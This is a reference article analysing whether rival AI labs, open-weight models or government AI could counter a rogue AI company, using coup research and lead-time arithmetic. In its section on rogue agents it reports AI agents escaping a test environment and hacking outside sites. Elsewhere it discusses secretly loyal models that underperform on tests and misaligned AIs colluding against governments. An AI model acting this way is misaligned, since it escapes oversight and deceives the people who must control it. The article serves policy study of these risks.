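# Rival AI Developers and Government AI as Counterweights to a Rogue AI Lab

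## What it means to counter a rogue AI developer with other AI

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the companies' leaders largely decide who may use them. A *rogue AI developer*, or *rogue lab*, is a company whose leaders use its AI to take power from the state or to resist the state unlawfully. A common reply to this worry is that the state could also use AI, whether from the company's competitors, from models that anyone can download, or from systems of its own. A *counterweight* is AI that a state could use against a rogue developer and that the developer does not control.

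### The scenario

A rogue AI developer is a company whose leaders control AI that nobody else has and turn it against their government. The most detailed account of how this might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Two of the dangers it describes apply most directly to company leaders. One is *exclusive access*, a small group's sole control of capabilities that would help it seize power, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The other is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve someone other than its apparent user. A chief executive who had replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until an army deployed weapons that answered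 to the chief executive.

Forethought illustrates exclusive access with an invented company. Its AI automates AI research, then most other work, and compresses years of invention into months. The company takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials.

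*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a slower scenario. A fictional firm, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors follow within months. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a single council. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other firm could seize the council outright, but they never declare a coup because their systems already steer every major decision.

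Forethought wrote in April 2025 that these dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems of that time. Estimates of their likelihood are personal judgements. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. It gives routes through a company leader about 8%, mainly because a company must first get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and can stop it. This reasoning takes both abilities for granted. If officials needed advanced AI to notice or stop the attempt, their ability to do so would be only as good as the AI they could get from someone other than the rogue developer.

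### Models, weights and the frontier

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It turns an input, such as a question or a block of code, into an output by calculating with a very large set of fixed numbers, called *weights* or parameters. The developer sets these numbers during training by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough specialised chips can run the model, copy it or train it further. Most leading American companies therefore keep the weights of their best models to themselves. Customers send requests to the company's servers and receive answers, and the company can monitor, restrict or cut off the service.

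The *frontier* consists of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not the public can use them. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, given enough hardware. One example is Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at its launch, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* explains that openness comes in degrees, since a developer may publish the weights with little documentation or under a licence that limits their use. In an emergency, the weights matter most to a state, because whoever holds them can keep the model running without the developer's help.

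### Who controls each counterweight

Rival labs control their own weights and servers. A government can buy their services, ask for more, or try to compel them, but each lab's executives would initially decide how fast and how fully to comply. They also decide which models to offer. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A state might therefore be unable to buy the rival model it most wants.

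Whoever holds a downloaded copy of an open-weight model controls it in practice. Moonshot AI cannot recall Kimi-K3, though it can decline to publish a successor. A state would also need enough hardware to run the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of one copy of Kimi-K3 alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, and a state would want to run many copies. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Google also develops frontier models, so an open-weight model running in a Google data centre would be of little use to a state if Google were the rogue developer.

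Government AI is AI that the state itself holds, either because a public laboratory trained it or because a company gave the state the weights to run on public hardware. A ministry's subscription to a commercial service does not count, because the supplier can end it. Government control also carries a risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company. The exchange appears in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.

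Under any of these headings, the AI has to be independent of the company it is meant to check. An army that buys all its AI from one supplier has no counterweight to that supplier, however advanced the systems are. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) imagines a scenario in which we are "forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", Anthropic's model. To avoid this dependence, Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with systems from several independent companies.

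### Looking back and looking forward

Any counterweight is likely to be weaker than the rogue developer's best model, and people usually express the difference in months. scaling01 points out that "months behind" can mean two things. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability.

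Suppose on 1 July a leader's model scores 120 on some scale of capability and a follower's model scores 100. The leader has been gaining 5 points a month, so it stood at 100 on 1 March, and the backward-looking gap is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 months. The follower gains only 2 points a month, so it will reach 120 on 1 May of the next year, and the forward-looking gap is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 months. If the follower instead gained 10 points a month, perhaps by learning from the leader's outputs, the forward-looking gap would shrink to 2 months while the backward-looking gap stayed at 4. The two gaps are equal only if the follower gains the 20 points as fast as the leader did.

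The backward-looking gap is a matter of record, at least for released models, while the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much each new model speeds up work on the next. For Moonshot AI, scaling01 puts the backward-looking gap at about five months and the forward-looking gap at about eight and a half, counted from the April launch of the Anthropic model that Moonshot would have to match. A government that has just discovered an attempt to seize power needs the forward-looking figure, because it has to know what AI it will have and when. Even that figure understates the leader's advantage, because the leader keeps improving while the follower catches up. In the invented example, the leader, at an unchanged pace, would be at 170 on the day the follower reached 120.

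### Four conditions

A state can counter a rogue developer with other AI only if some AI beyond the developer's reach is still running when the state needs it. Competition today does not guarantee this. In the Apex story, rivals start only months behind, but the government then merges them all into one council whose systems all run on Apex's architecture.

The AI used as a counterweight must also be capable enough for the job. A weaker model might patch a known software flaw but miss a secret loyalty that a stronger model conceals, which is why Forethought worries about auditors whose AI is worse than the inspected company's. A model's general reputation is a poor guide to whether it is capable enough for a particular task. Moonshot AI published results for Kimi-K3 on 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 found none for cyber security or biology, two areas where a state would need to know what the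 model can do. This condition doesn't settle how large a lead would let a company defeat an army.

The state must then be able to use the model. This requires the owner's consent or legal authority to use the model without it, hardware that the rogue developer cannot switch off, and staff who can connect the model to sensitive systems and evaluate its output.

Finally, it must be ready in time. An inequality expresses this last condition:

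**D + max(F, L) ≤ S**

*S* is the time from the start of the attempt until nobody can reverse it. *D* is the time from the start until the state detects it. *F*, the *fielding time*, is the time between deciding to use another developer's model and relying on it in real work. *L* is the time until the available model is good enough, or zero if it already is. The inequality is this reference's own way of sorting evidence and is not established in the literature.

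*F* and *L* both start at detection, assuming the state decides at once; any delay in deciding counts toward *D*. The formula takes the larger of *F* and *L* because officials can install and test today's model while its developer improves the next one. This is optimistic, because if the improved model forced officials to repeat their tests from the beginning, *F* and *L* would add up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt becomes irreversible after 12 months, the state detects it after 5, fielding takes 3, and the best available model needs another 6 months to become good enough. If fielding overlaps with the wait for a better model, the counterweight arrives after 5 + 6 = 11 months, one month before the deadline. Cutting the fielding time from 3 months to 1 changes nothing, because the state must still wait for the better model. Detecting the attempt two months later delays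 arrival to 13 months, which is too late. If the attempt instead becomes irreversible after only 6 months, even a model that is good enough from the first day arrives too late, after 5 + 3 = 8 months, and the state succeeds only if it had the model in service before the attempt began.

The two invented stories make the inequality hard to satisfy in different ways. Forethought's robot-building company leaves little time before the end, and it can build in secret because it needs no human workers who might talk. Apex takes six years, but detection may never happen because the companies under suspicion own the systems that filter the council's information, the news and the advice that citizens receive. Leading companies can also hide their capabilities. Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule obliged companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally, and that a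 secretly loyal model could be instructed to underperform on tests.

*L* is the hardest term to determine because it depends on what "good enough" means. If the state needs AI as capable as the leader's at the moment of detection, *L* is the forward-looking gap. If less capable AI will do, *L* is shorter and may be zero. If the state needs to match a leader that keeps improving faster than everyone else, it never catches up and *L* is infinite, as with the follower that gains 2 points a month while the leader gains 5. Forethought and Cotra both worry about a version of this, in which AI that improves AI turns a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

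### Rogue leaders and rogue agents

Everything so far concerns people who misuse AI that obeys them. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, may also act without authorization from anyone, even the leaders of the company that made them. *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) describes an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, raised both dangers. He fears that researchers will lose control of superintelligent systems, and that if they keep control, a tiny group will hold more power than any group in history.

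There is no known case of a rogue developer, and the incidents of 2026 involved agents. By Burg and Jekielek's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation joined an unsanctioned message board between late June and mid-July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At least 700 of them broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given them an impossible task and relaxed some of its usual safety protocols. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*.

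Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack disagree about what the agents were doing, though in both, no executive ordered it. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not aim to take over fully or treat humans as obstacles. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and regards them as powerful tools that can still do damage.

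The incidents are partial evidence for this scenario. A company whose agents misbehave has good reason to stop them, and it can search its own logs, shut down its own servers and warn the victims. If the developer itself is rogue, the adversary owns the logs and servers. The incidents can therefore help estimate *F*, the time outsiders need to put another developer's model to work. They are much less useful for estimating *D*, because nobody at the top of the company was trying to conceal a plan.

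A competitor's AI can help counter a lab's rogue leaders because other people control it, but if the lab's AI agents have gone rogue, the competitor's AI may have the same flaw. Cotra observes that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, and that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces were both badly misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), they might cooperate to disempower both governments.

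The dangers can also occur together. Forethought describes leaders who stage a coup with AI they wrongly believe to be loyal, then lose power to it. 80,000 Hours sees some protection in this possibility, because people who suspect their AI might turn on them have less reason to attempt a power grab with it.

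## The case that rival labs and open models would hold a rogue lab in check

An executive who tried to seize power with a company's AI would face opponents with AI of their own, including the government, competing companies and everyone who had downloaded a capable model. Some writers conclude that the prospect of fighting all of them at once should discourage the attempt.

### The argument step by step

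Several companies build models near the frontier, so a rogue lab's best model will probably be only somewhat better than its competitors' best. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink as costs rise, but it also cites evidence that points the other way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has a dataset of the models that cost the most to train. Four groups built the ones from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty have built such models since. Catching up also gets easier, because the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. A follower could match today's best model with about a third of the computation after one year and a ninth after two. A state under attack can't wait that long, so the argument relies mainly on competitors that are already close behind.

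Forethought warns that a leading project could lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training runs. Either move would hold back the next generation of rival models, but neither would erase the copies of open-weight models that governments, universities and companies already run on their own machines.

The state adds courts, police, armed forces and physical access to data centres, which the competitors lack. It can buy the AI it needs, and it may be able to compel a reluctant seller. In the United States, for example, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others.

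The rogue lab must therefore beat the state and its competitors together. Kokotajlo (2019), who disputes this conclusion, paraphrases the argument for it. In this argument, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Advances spread through trade and theft, so other projects will always be only slightly less powerful, and coalitions will act to counterbalance the front-runner.

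Ten labs that pool their computing power can run far more copies of their models than any one of them could alone. This helps with work that can be split among many copies, such as searching a country's software for flaws, but it helps much less with a task that none of their models can do.

### Why second best might be enough

The argument also depends on AI weaker than the rogue lab's being enough to hold that lab in check. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives one reason to think so. It argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world, and its military capabilities would be almost as great as the better AI's. On this view, armies and companies would have been using nearly extraordinary models for some time before any lab had an extraordinary one.

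Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", which he defines in *Arguments about fast takeoff* as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The name is misleading, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

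Even if Christiano is right that slightly worse AI will come first, that AI could be the rogue lab's own previous model. The argument therefore needs a further premise about who would own the weaker AI, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supply one. They expect commercial developers to license out copies of advanced AI, and they expect a slow takeoff to give competitors time to bring alternatives up to speed. The result would be several powerful projects and, in the short term, something closer to the existing balance of power, though they don't think it is clear whether this would be good overall. Only the competitors' alternatives would help counter a rogue lab, because the lab could cut off or tamper with copies it had licensed out.

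Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives another reason, that defence may be easier than attack. His essay appears with replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, an AI that no longer shares human goals kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors and air filters by then.

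His disease example shows how he expects weaker defences to combine. He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection of infection threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these reduce transmission 18-fold, which he reckons would stop even measles from spreading.

A company that wants to rule a country needs the population alive and obedient, so Buterin's arguments about hacking and persuasion bear more directly on a coup. An attacker who alone has AI that finds software flaws will find many, but if such AI is widely available, developers can run it on their own code and fix the flaws before release. Buterin expects this to favour the defender in the end, though he concedes that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field. His evidence is a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from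 a survey by an AI research tool. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI that points out manipulation, which would be only slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them.

Buterin himself says that all this depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not control all the local bodies that provide physical security. It must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, because governments might all come to depend on one supplier.

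In his comments on the essay, Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation by a rival company with trustworthy AI could defeat any particular attack, but he doubts that such a rival would still exist. He expects the leading companies to absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, and he thinks that even a surviving rival would probably lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, replied that AI would need years to roll out physical infrastructure, so a six-month lag seems tolerable. They disagree partly about which resources would decide the contest. A slightly slower competitor would have time to respond to a plan that needs new factories and drones, but may not have time to respond to one that consists of breaking into existing systems.

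Buterin has also explained when his reasoning would fail. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, a developer that is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If capability on some scale doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to three months, the leader becomes four times as capable. The worst case in his account is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, which lets whoever finds it reach the next discoveries first.

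### Deterrence

The counterweights could deter an attack even if they never won a fight. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. The same reasoning applies to a lab's chief executive, who also has a great deal to lose.

Suppose an executive values ruling the country at 100, prison at 0 and the present job at 80. For this person, trying to seize power is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 80%. A competitor's AI that cut the chance from 90% to 70% would deter the executive, even though the attempt would still probably succeed. But if the government were about to break up the company and the job were worth only 20, any chance above 20% would make the attempt worthwhile.

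Deterrence is therefore weakest when a state moves against a company, as in Forethought's story of the robot-building firm. A government planning such a move would want its alternative suppliers working before announcing the move.

Deterrence also depends on what the executive believes. Competitors' models won't deter an executive who expects their owners to stay out of the conflict, and it is uncertain whether those owners would help. An executive who trusts an overconfident AI adviser may also misjudge the chance of success. The threat of resistance works best against a sudden, visible seizure of power, because a company that gains influence gradually, like Apex in the 80,000 Hours story, may never do anything that its rivals recognise as an attack.

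Forethought also suspects that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy opening. Modest obstacles could stop them, even if a determined plotter would get past those obstacles.

### What governments would do beforehand

Forethought writes that if everyone had access to the capabilities that help with seizing power, "different actors could keep each other in check". It expects access to become concentrated instead, because fewer projects will reach the frontier and a few leaders may monopolise the best models within each project. Its proposals are meant to make access widespread.

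One proposal is to buy military AI from several independent companies. But if three companies build a country's drones and all three use the same lab's AI to design or pilot them, that lab could still compromise every drone. Forethought therefore wants several AI projects to be involved in designing and controlling the weapons. It also wants humans to hold remote off-switches that don't depend on the AI behaving as intended.

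The same reasoning applies to advice. If senior officers all consulted one AI system, whoever controlled it could make every copy recommend supporting a coup at the same moment. Officers with a second, independent system would at least see that the two disagreed. Projects with similar capabilities could also supply AI to monitor each other's systems in high-stakes settings, which Forethought gives as one reason not to merge all development into one project.

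Another proposal is to share strong capabilities with several bodies. Because some of these capabilities would help terrorists or hostile states, which bodies should have access depends on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the military; others later, under monitoring |
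| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategic advice | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Forethought asks that no team or small group of executives have much stronger AI research capabilities than others, whether through better models or more computing power. Giving every group the same model is not enough if one of them can run it on far more computers.

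Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a partial example. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* describes how the company gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, privileged access to its model Mythos for defensive work on their systems. Anthropic chose the partners and could presumably end their access, so the arrangement would give them little to use against Anthropic itself. But Anthropic couldn't undo the fixes they had already made, just as a developer can't take back a model that others have downloaded.

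Buterin wants advanced capabilities to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, supports public AI projects, and thinks hostility to open-weight models has become riskier. But he also favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and does not call faster frontier progress good merely because the results are open. He regards military-adjacent actors as the main source of risk and opposes exempting them from such a treaty, so his position would not support a programme that simply gave every rival's best model to the armed forces.

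### What parallel armies do to coups

Governments have long applied the same principle to their own armies. In *counterbalancing*, a government keeps separate armed forces, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia, so that the regular army can't easily seize power alone.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has tested whether coup attempts fail more often where parallel security forces exist. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combines data that follow many countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies, which help to explain any difference. Her later book draws on a dataset covering security forces in 100 countries, according to Liebell's podcast interview *Erica de De Bruin, "How to Prevent Coups D'État"*.

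Coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with separate forces. De Bruin found that this is mostly because separate forces give some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because they make it harder for plotters to coordinate.

Counterbalancing doesn't reliably deter coup attempts, though. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2020) finds that it creates resentment in the regular military, which can provoke new attempts. An earlier conference paper made the stronger claim that counterbalancing frequently provokes the coups it is supposed to prevent, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*.

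A ruler's overall safety depends on both how often coups are attempted and how often they succeed. In an invented example, if the yearly chance of an attempt rises from 10% to 15% and the chance that it succeeds falls from 50% to 20%, the yearly chance of a successful coup falls from 5% to 3%. The ruler is safer, but the country faces 50% more attempts, and people may die in the ones that fail.

Creating the new force may be an especially dangerous moment. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) addresses the puzzle of how dictators manage to divide their security forces despite a significant risk of military retaliation, and builds on research that holds that timing is essential to the success of such measures.

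### How far the comparison with AI suppliers holds

De Bruin's results suggest that whether somebody has a reason to fight back matters more than how hard a conspiracy is to organise. Buying from several suppliers might make a conspiracy harder, since plotters at one company would need partners at another. But Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. An army that bought half its drones from each of two labs would be little safer if nobody had the authority to order one half to stop the other.

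The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* opens with a quotation about coups in which well-coordinated plotters need no visible troop movements and "simply announce that they have taken power". Such an announcement works if potential opponents believe that everyone else has given in. A rogue lab that ran a government's communications could create that impression, but officials with an independent AI system could check whether it was true.

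The findings on provocation probably apply in part to AI labs. A dominant AI supplier may resent a government that funds its competitor, as an army resents a well-paid presidential guard, and its leaders may decide to act before the competitor is ready. Governments therefore have a reason to spread contracts early, while no lab yet has the means to retaliate. This is only an analogy, and there is no comparable record of AI companies to use in estimating the risk.

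The comparison fails most seriously on relative strength. A regular army can't reprogram a presidential guard, but a lab with a large lead in hacking might take over a weaker competitor's systems. Forethought even raises the possibility that a leading project could make its rivals' models secretly loyal to it. People in parallel forces can also refuse an order, and they may lose their jobs or lives if a coup succeeds. An AI system resists only if someone has trained or instructed it to, so the incentive to resist has to lie with its owners and the officials who command it. A competing lab also answers to its own executives, whereas a presidential guard takes its orders from the ruler.

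De Bruin's evidence also comes from a different setting. She told Hamilton College (*De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*) that she had never expected anyone to think her book relevant to the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The book measures whether rulers, many of them dictators, stay in power. A force that protects any incumbent would not help if the head of state were the one misusing AI.

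Rivals strong enough to resist a rogue lab also create risks. De Bruin's interview with Liebell discusses the possibility that counterbalancing weakens a regime in the long term or affects the likelihood of civil war. If two labs of similar strength supplied opposing parts of a country's security forces, neither side might be able to win quickly, and a failed coup could turn into a long conflict.

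## The case that a lead of a few months could become decisive

Counterweights work best if several developers stay close to the frontier and a defender loses little by being slightly behind. Forethought doubts both conditions, arguing in its coup report that only one or a few projects may remain at the frontier by the time AI can help someone seize power, and that a lead of a few months could then equal years of progress at today's pace.

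A company with exclusive access to the best capabilities could design weapons or plan a campaign from its own data centres, even if the government had never adopted its systems. A secret loyalty, by contrast, matters only where somebody deploys the disloyal model.

### Why few developers might remain

As of April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Forethought expects the leading group to shrink further, partly because the cost of developing a frontier model rises, by its figures, about 2.5-fold each year. It cites estimates that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027 and that the largest training clusters could cost over a trillion by 2030. Once a model exists, serving another customer costs little. Industries with such high fixed costs and low costs per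 added customer tend toward monopoly, because the firm with the most customers has a lower fixed cost per customer than any newcomer.

The cost of training the best AI model can rise while the cost of matching older models falls. Suppose today's best model costs $100 million to train. In two years the best model would cost about $625 million, while matching today's would take a ninth of the computation, or about $11 million if computing prices stayed the same. A company with only $100 million to spend could then easily match today's best model but could not reach the new frontier. Forethought says that groups with less money can often replicate frontier capabilities a year or two later. A delay of that length puts a defender at a much greater disadvantage when AI is improving quickly.

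A government could also end the competition by merging the companies' work, either to keep it from terrorists and rival states or to pool computing power. Forethought thinks this could give the merged project a lead of many years. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a state programme like the one that built the first atomic bomb. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the US government puts frontier AI under a single authority in 2030, and its director makes the military's future AI secretly loyal to himself. No outside organisation can detect this because the project is ahead of everyone who might inspect its work.

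Forethought also gives reasons why the number of frontier developers might grow, though it considers them weaker overall. It cites the rise since 2020 in the number of groups training very expensive models, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best with relatively little computation. Growing profits may also attract new companies, and thieves may try harder to steal the weights of better models. Most of these reasons concern models near the frontier, so they help the case for counterweights only if a nearly leading model is good enough. Stolen weights help a state under attack only if that state stole them or the thief is willing to share them.

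### How a leader could stay ahead

A company with a large enough temporary lead could use it to gain more time. Forethought suggests it might sabotage its competitors, lobby against them in the name of national security, or buy more chips, including chips designed by its own superintelligent AI.

Access could narrow inside the company too. Many employees now need the strongest models for their research, but that need would end once AI did the research. A chief executive could also demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, on the grounds that it would raise productivity or reduce legal liability. Executives influence who gets computing power as well, and the same model can perform better with more of it. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from around 20% to around 80% when it used more computation to answer.

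Forethought also estimates how many AI workers a leading company could run. By 2030 the largest company might be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies. Working around the clock, they would do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the copies would equal between a quarter of that workforce and 2,500 times that workforce. A competitor with an equally good model and half the computing power could run half as many copies.

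A company might gain a lasting monopoly without breaking the law. Forethought describes a company that grows faster than the rest of the country until it controls most of the country's resources and becomes the government in practice. For example, if a company produced 1% of national output and doubled its production every year while the rest of the economy grew by 5% a year, it would produce more than half of national output in the eighth year. Competitors and legislators would have those eight years to respond, so only a company whose lead lasts much longer than a few months could take this route.

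### Three years of progress in four months

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI progress accelerates enough. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems do the next round of research faster, so progress speeds up even without more chips. Forethought's coup report cites a forthcoming estimate by Davidson of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Forethought compares this to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Buying more chips, designing better ones or giving a larger share of them to research would speed progress further.

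The later published version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, puts the chance at about 60% that more than three years of progress will fit into less than one year, and at about 20% that more than ten years will. The first estimate rose from 40% to 60%, but the period also tripled from four months to a year, so the rise doesn't show greater confidence. The longer period would leave a follower less far behind. If three years of progress were spread evenly over one year, the pace would be three times the recent one, and a four-month lead would equal 12 months of ordinary progress. At the April estimate's pace, nine times the recent one, it would equal 36 months.

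The percentages come from a simulation that repeatedly draws values for uncertain quantities, including how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. To estimate that limit, one author interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become, then asked reviewers to check the results. Replying to comments, the author called these estimates especially speculative and accepted as fair the criticism that the range should be much wider, which would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions. The 60% is therefore a structured guess, and it also assumes that AI can do all AI research.

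### What a four-month lead turns into

If capability is measured in months of ordinary progress, a developer working at the recent pace gains 1 point a month. Suppose the leader is at 0 on the day its AI takes over all its research, and a follower four months behind is at −4. Over the next four months, the leader gains 36 points, as in the April estimate, while the follower, still relying on human researchers, gains 4. The leader is then at 36 and the follower at 0.

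The follower has reached the level the leader had four months ago, so by that measure it is still four months behind. But the gap in capability has grown from 4 points to 36. At its old pace, the follower would need three years to reach the leader's present level.

The follower is also now at the level where the leader's acceleration began. If its own AI takes over research and improves just as fast, it will reach 36 at month 8, making the forward-looking gap four months instead of three years, though the leader will have passed 36 by then. The table shows where both would be at month 8, depending on what each does after month 4.

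| After month 4 | Leader at month 8 | Follower at month 8 | Gap in capability | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader slows to 1 point a month; follower never accelerates | 40 | 4 | 36 points | About 7.6 months |
| Leader slows to 1 point a month; follower gains 9 a month | 40 | 36 | 4 points | 4 months |
| Leader continues at 9 points a month; follower gains 9 a month | 72 | 36 | 36 points | 4 months |
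| Leader speeds up to 18 points a month; follower gains 9 a month | 108 | 36 | 72 points | 4 months |

The follower is four months behind in every row where it accelerates, yet the capability gap ranges from 4 to 72 points. Knowing that competitors are four months behind is therefore little help in judging how useful they would be against a rogue lab, unless one also knows how fast the leader is moving.

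If the leader's progress levels off, its advantage is temporary. Suppose the leader starts 4 points ahead and gains 9 points a month until month 4, then 1 point a month, while the follower gains 1 point a month until month 4, then 9. The gap reaches 20 points at month 2, peaks at 36 at month 4 and falls back to 20 at month 6. A plotter who needed a 20-point advantage would have four months to act, and one who needed 40 points would never have the chance.

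A state trying to stop the attempt would have to act before the same deadline. Suppose it detects the attempt at month 4, the attempt becomes irreversible at month 6, and fielding a model takes less than a month. If the state needs a 36-point model, the follower will supply one at month 8, which is too late. If a 10-point model is enough, the follower will have one shortly after month 5. A follower with fewer chips might also accelerate more slowly. At half the leader's speed, it would reach 36 points at month 12.

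### Bostrom's technology races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already compared the length of a lead with the length of the acceleration in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that the book introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. A company that wanted to rule a single country would need a smaller lead.

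Bostrom asked whether a second project would begin its takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, before the first had finished. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the frontrunner will almost certainly finish before any other project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects could be going through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way, depending on how far apart the competitors are.

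To judge the likely distance, he compiled the dates on which different countries acquired strategically important technologies. These are the first two countries in five of those races:

| Technology | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 |
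| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 |

The gaps range from less than a month, between the first two human spaceflights, to about five years. If AI developers were similarly far apart, a takeoff of a few weeks would usually leave one winner, and a takeoff of ten years would not. The table doesn't show which is more likely, because it has no data on how long a takeoff would last. It also covers states that spent heavily to catch one another, whereas a commercial competitor might run out of money.

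A monopoly didn't lead to domination in these cases. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. It is debatable whether it could have, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived enormous losses in the war.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that one project could gain a decisive lead at 30% or more, even under Christiano's picture of gradual change, which had seemed to make a single winner unlikely. For the sake of argument, he supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

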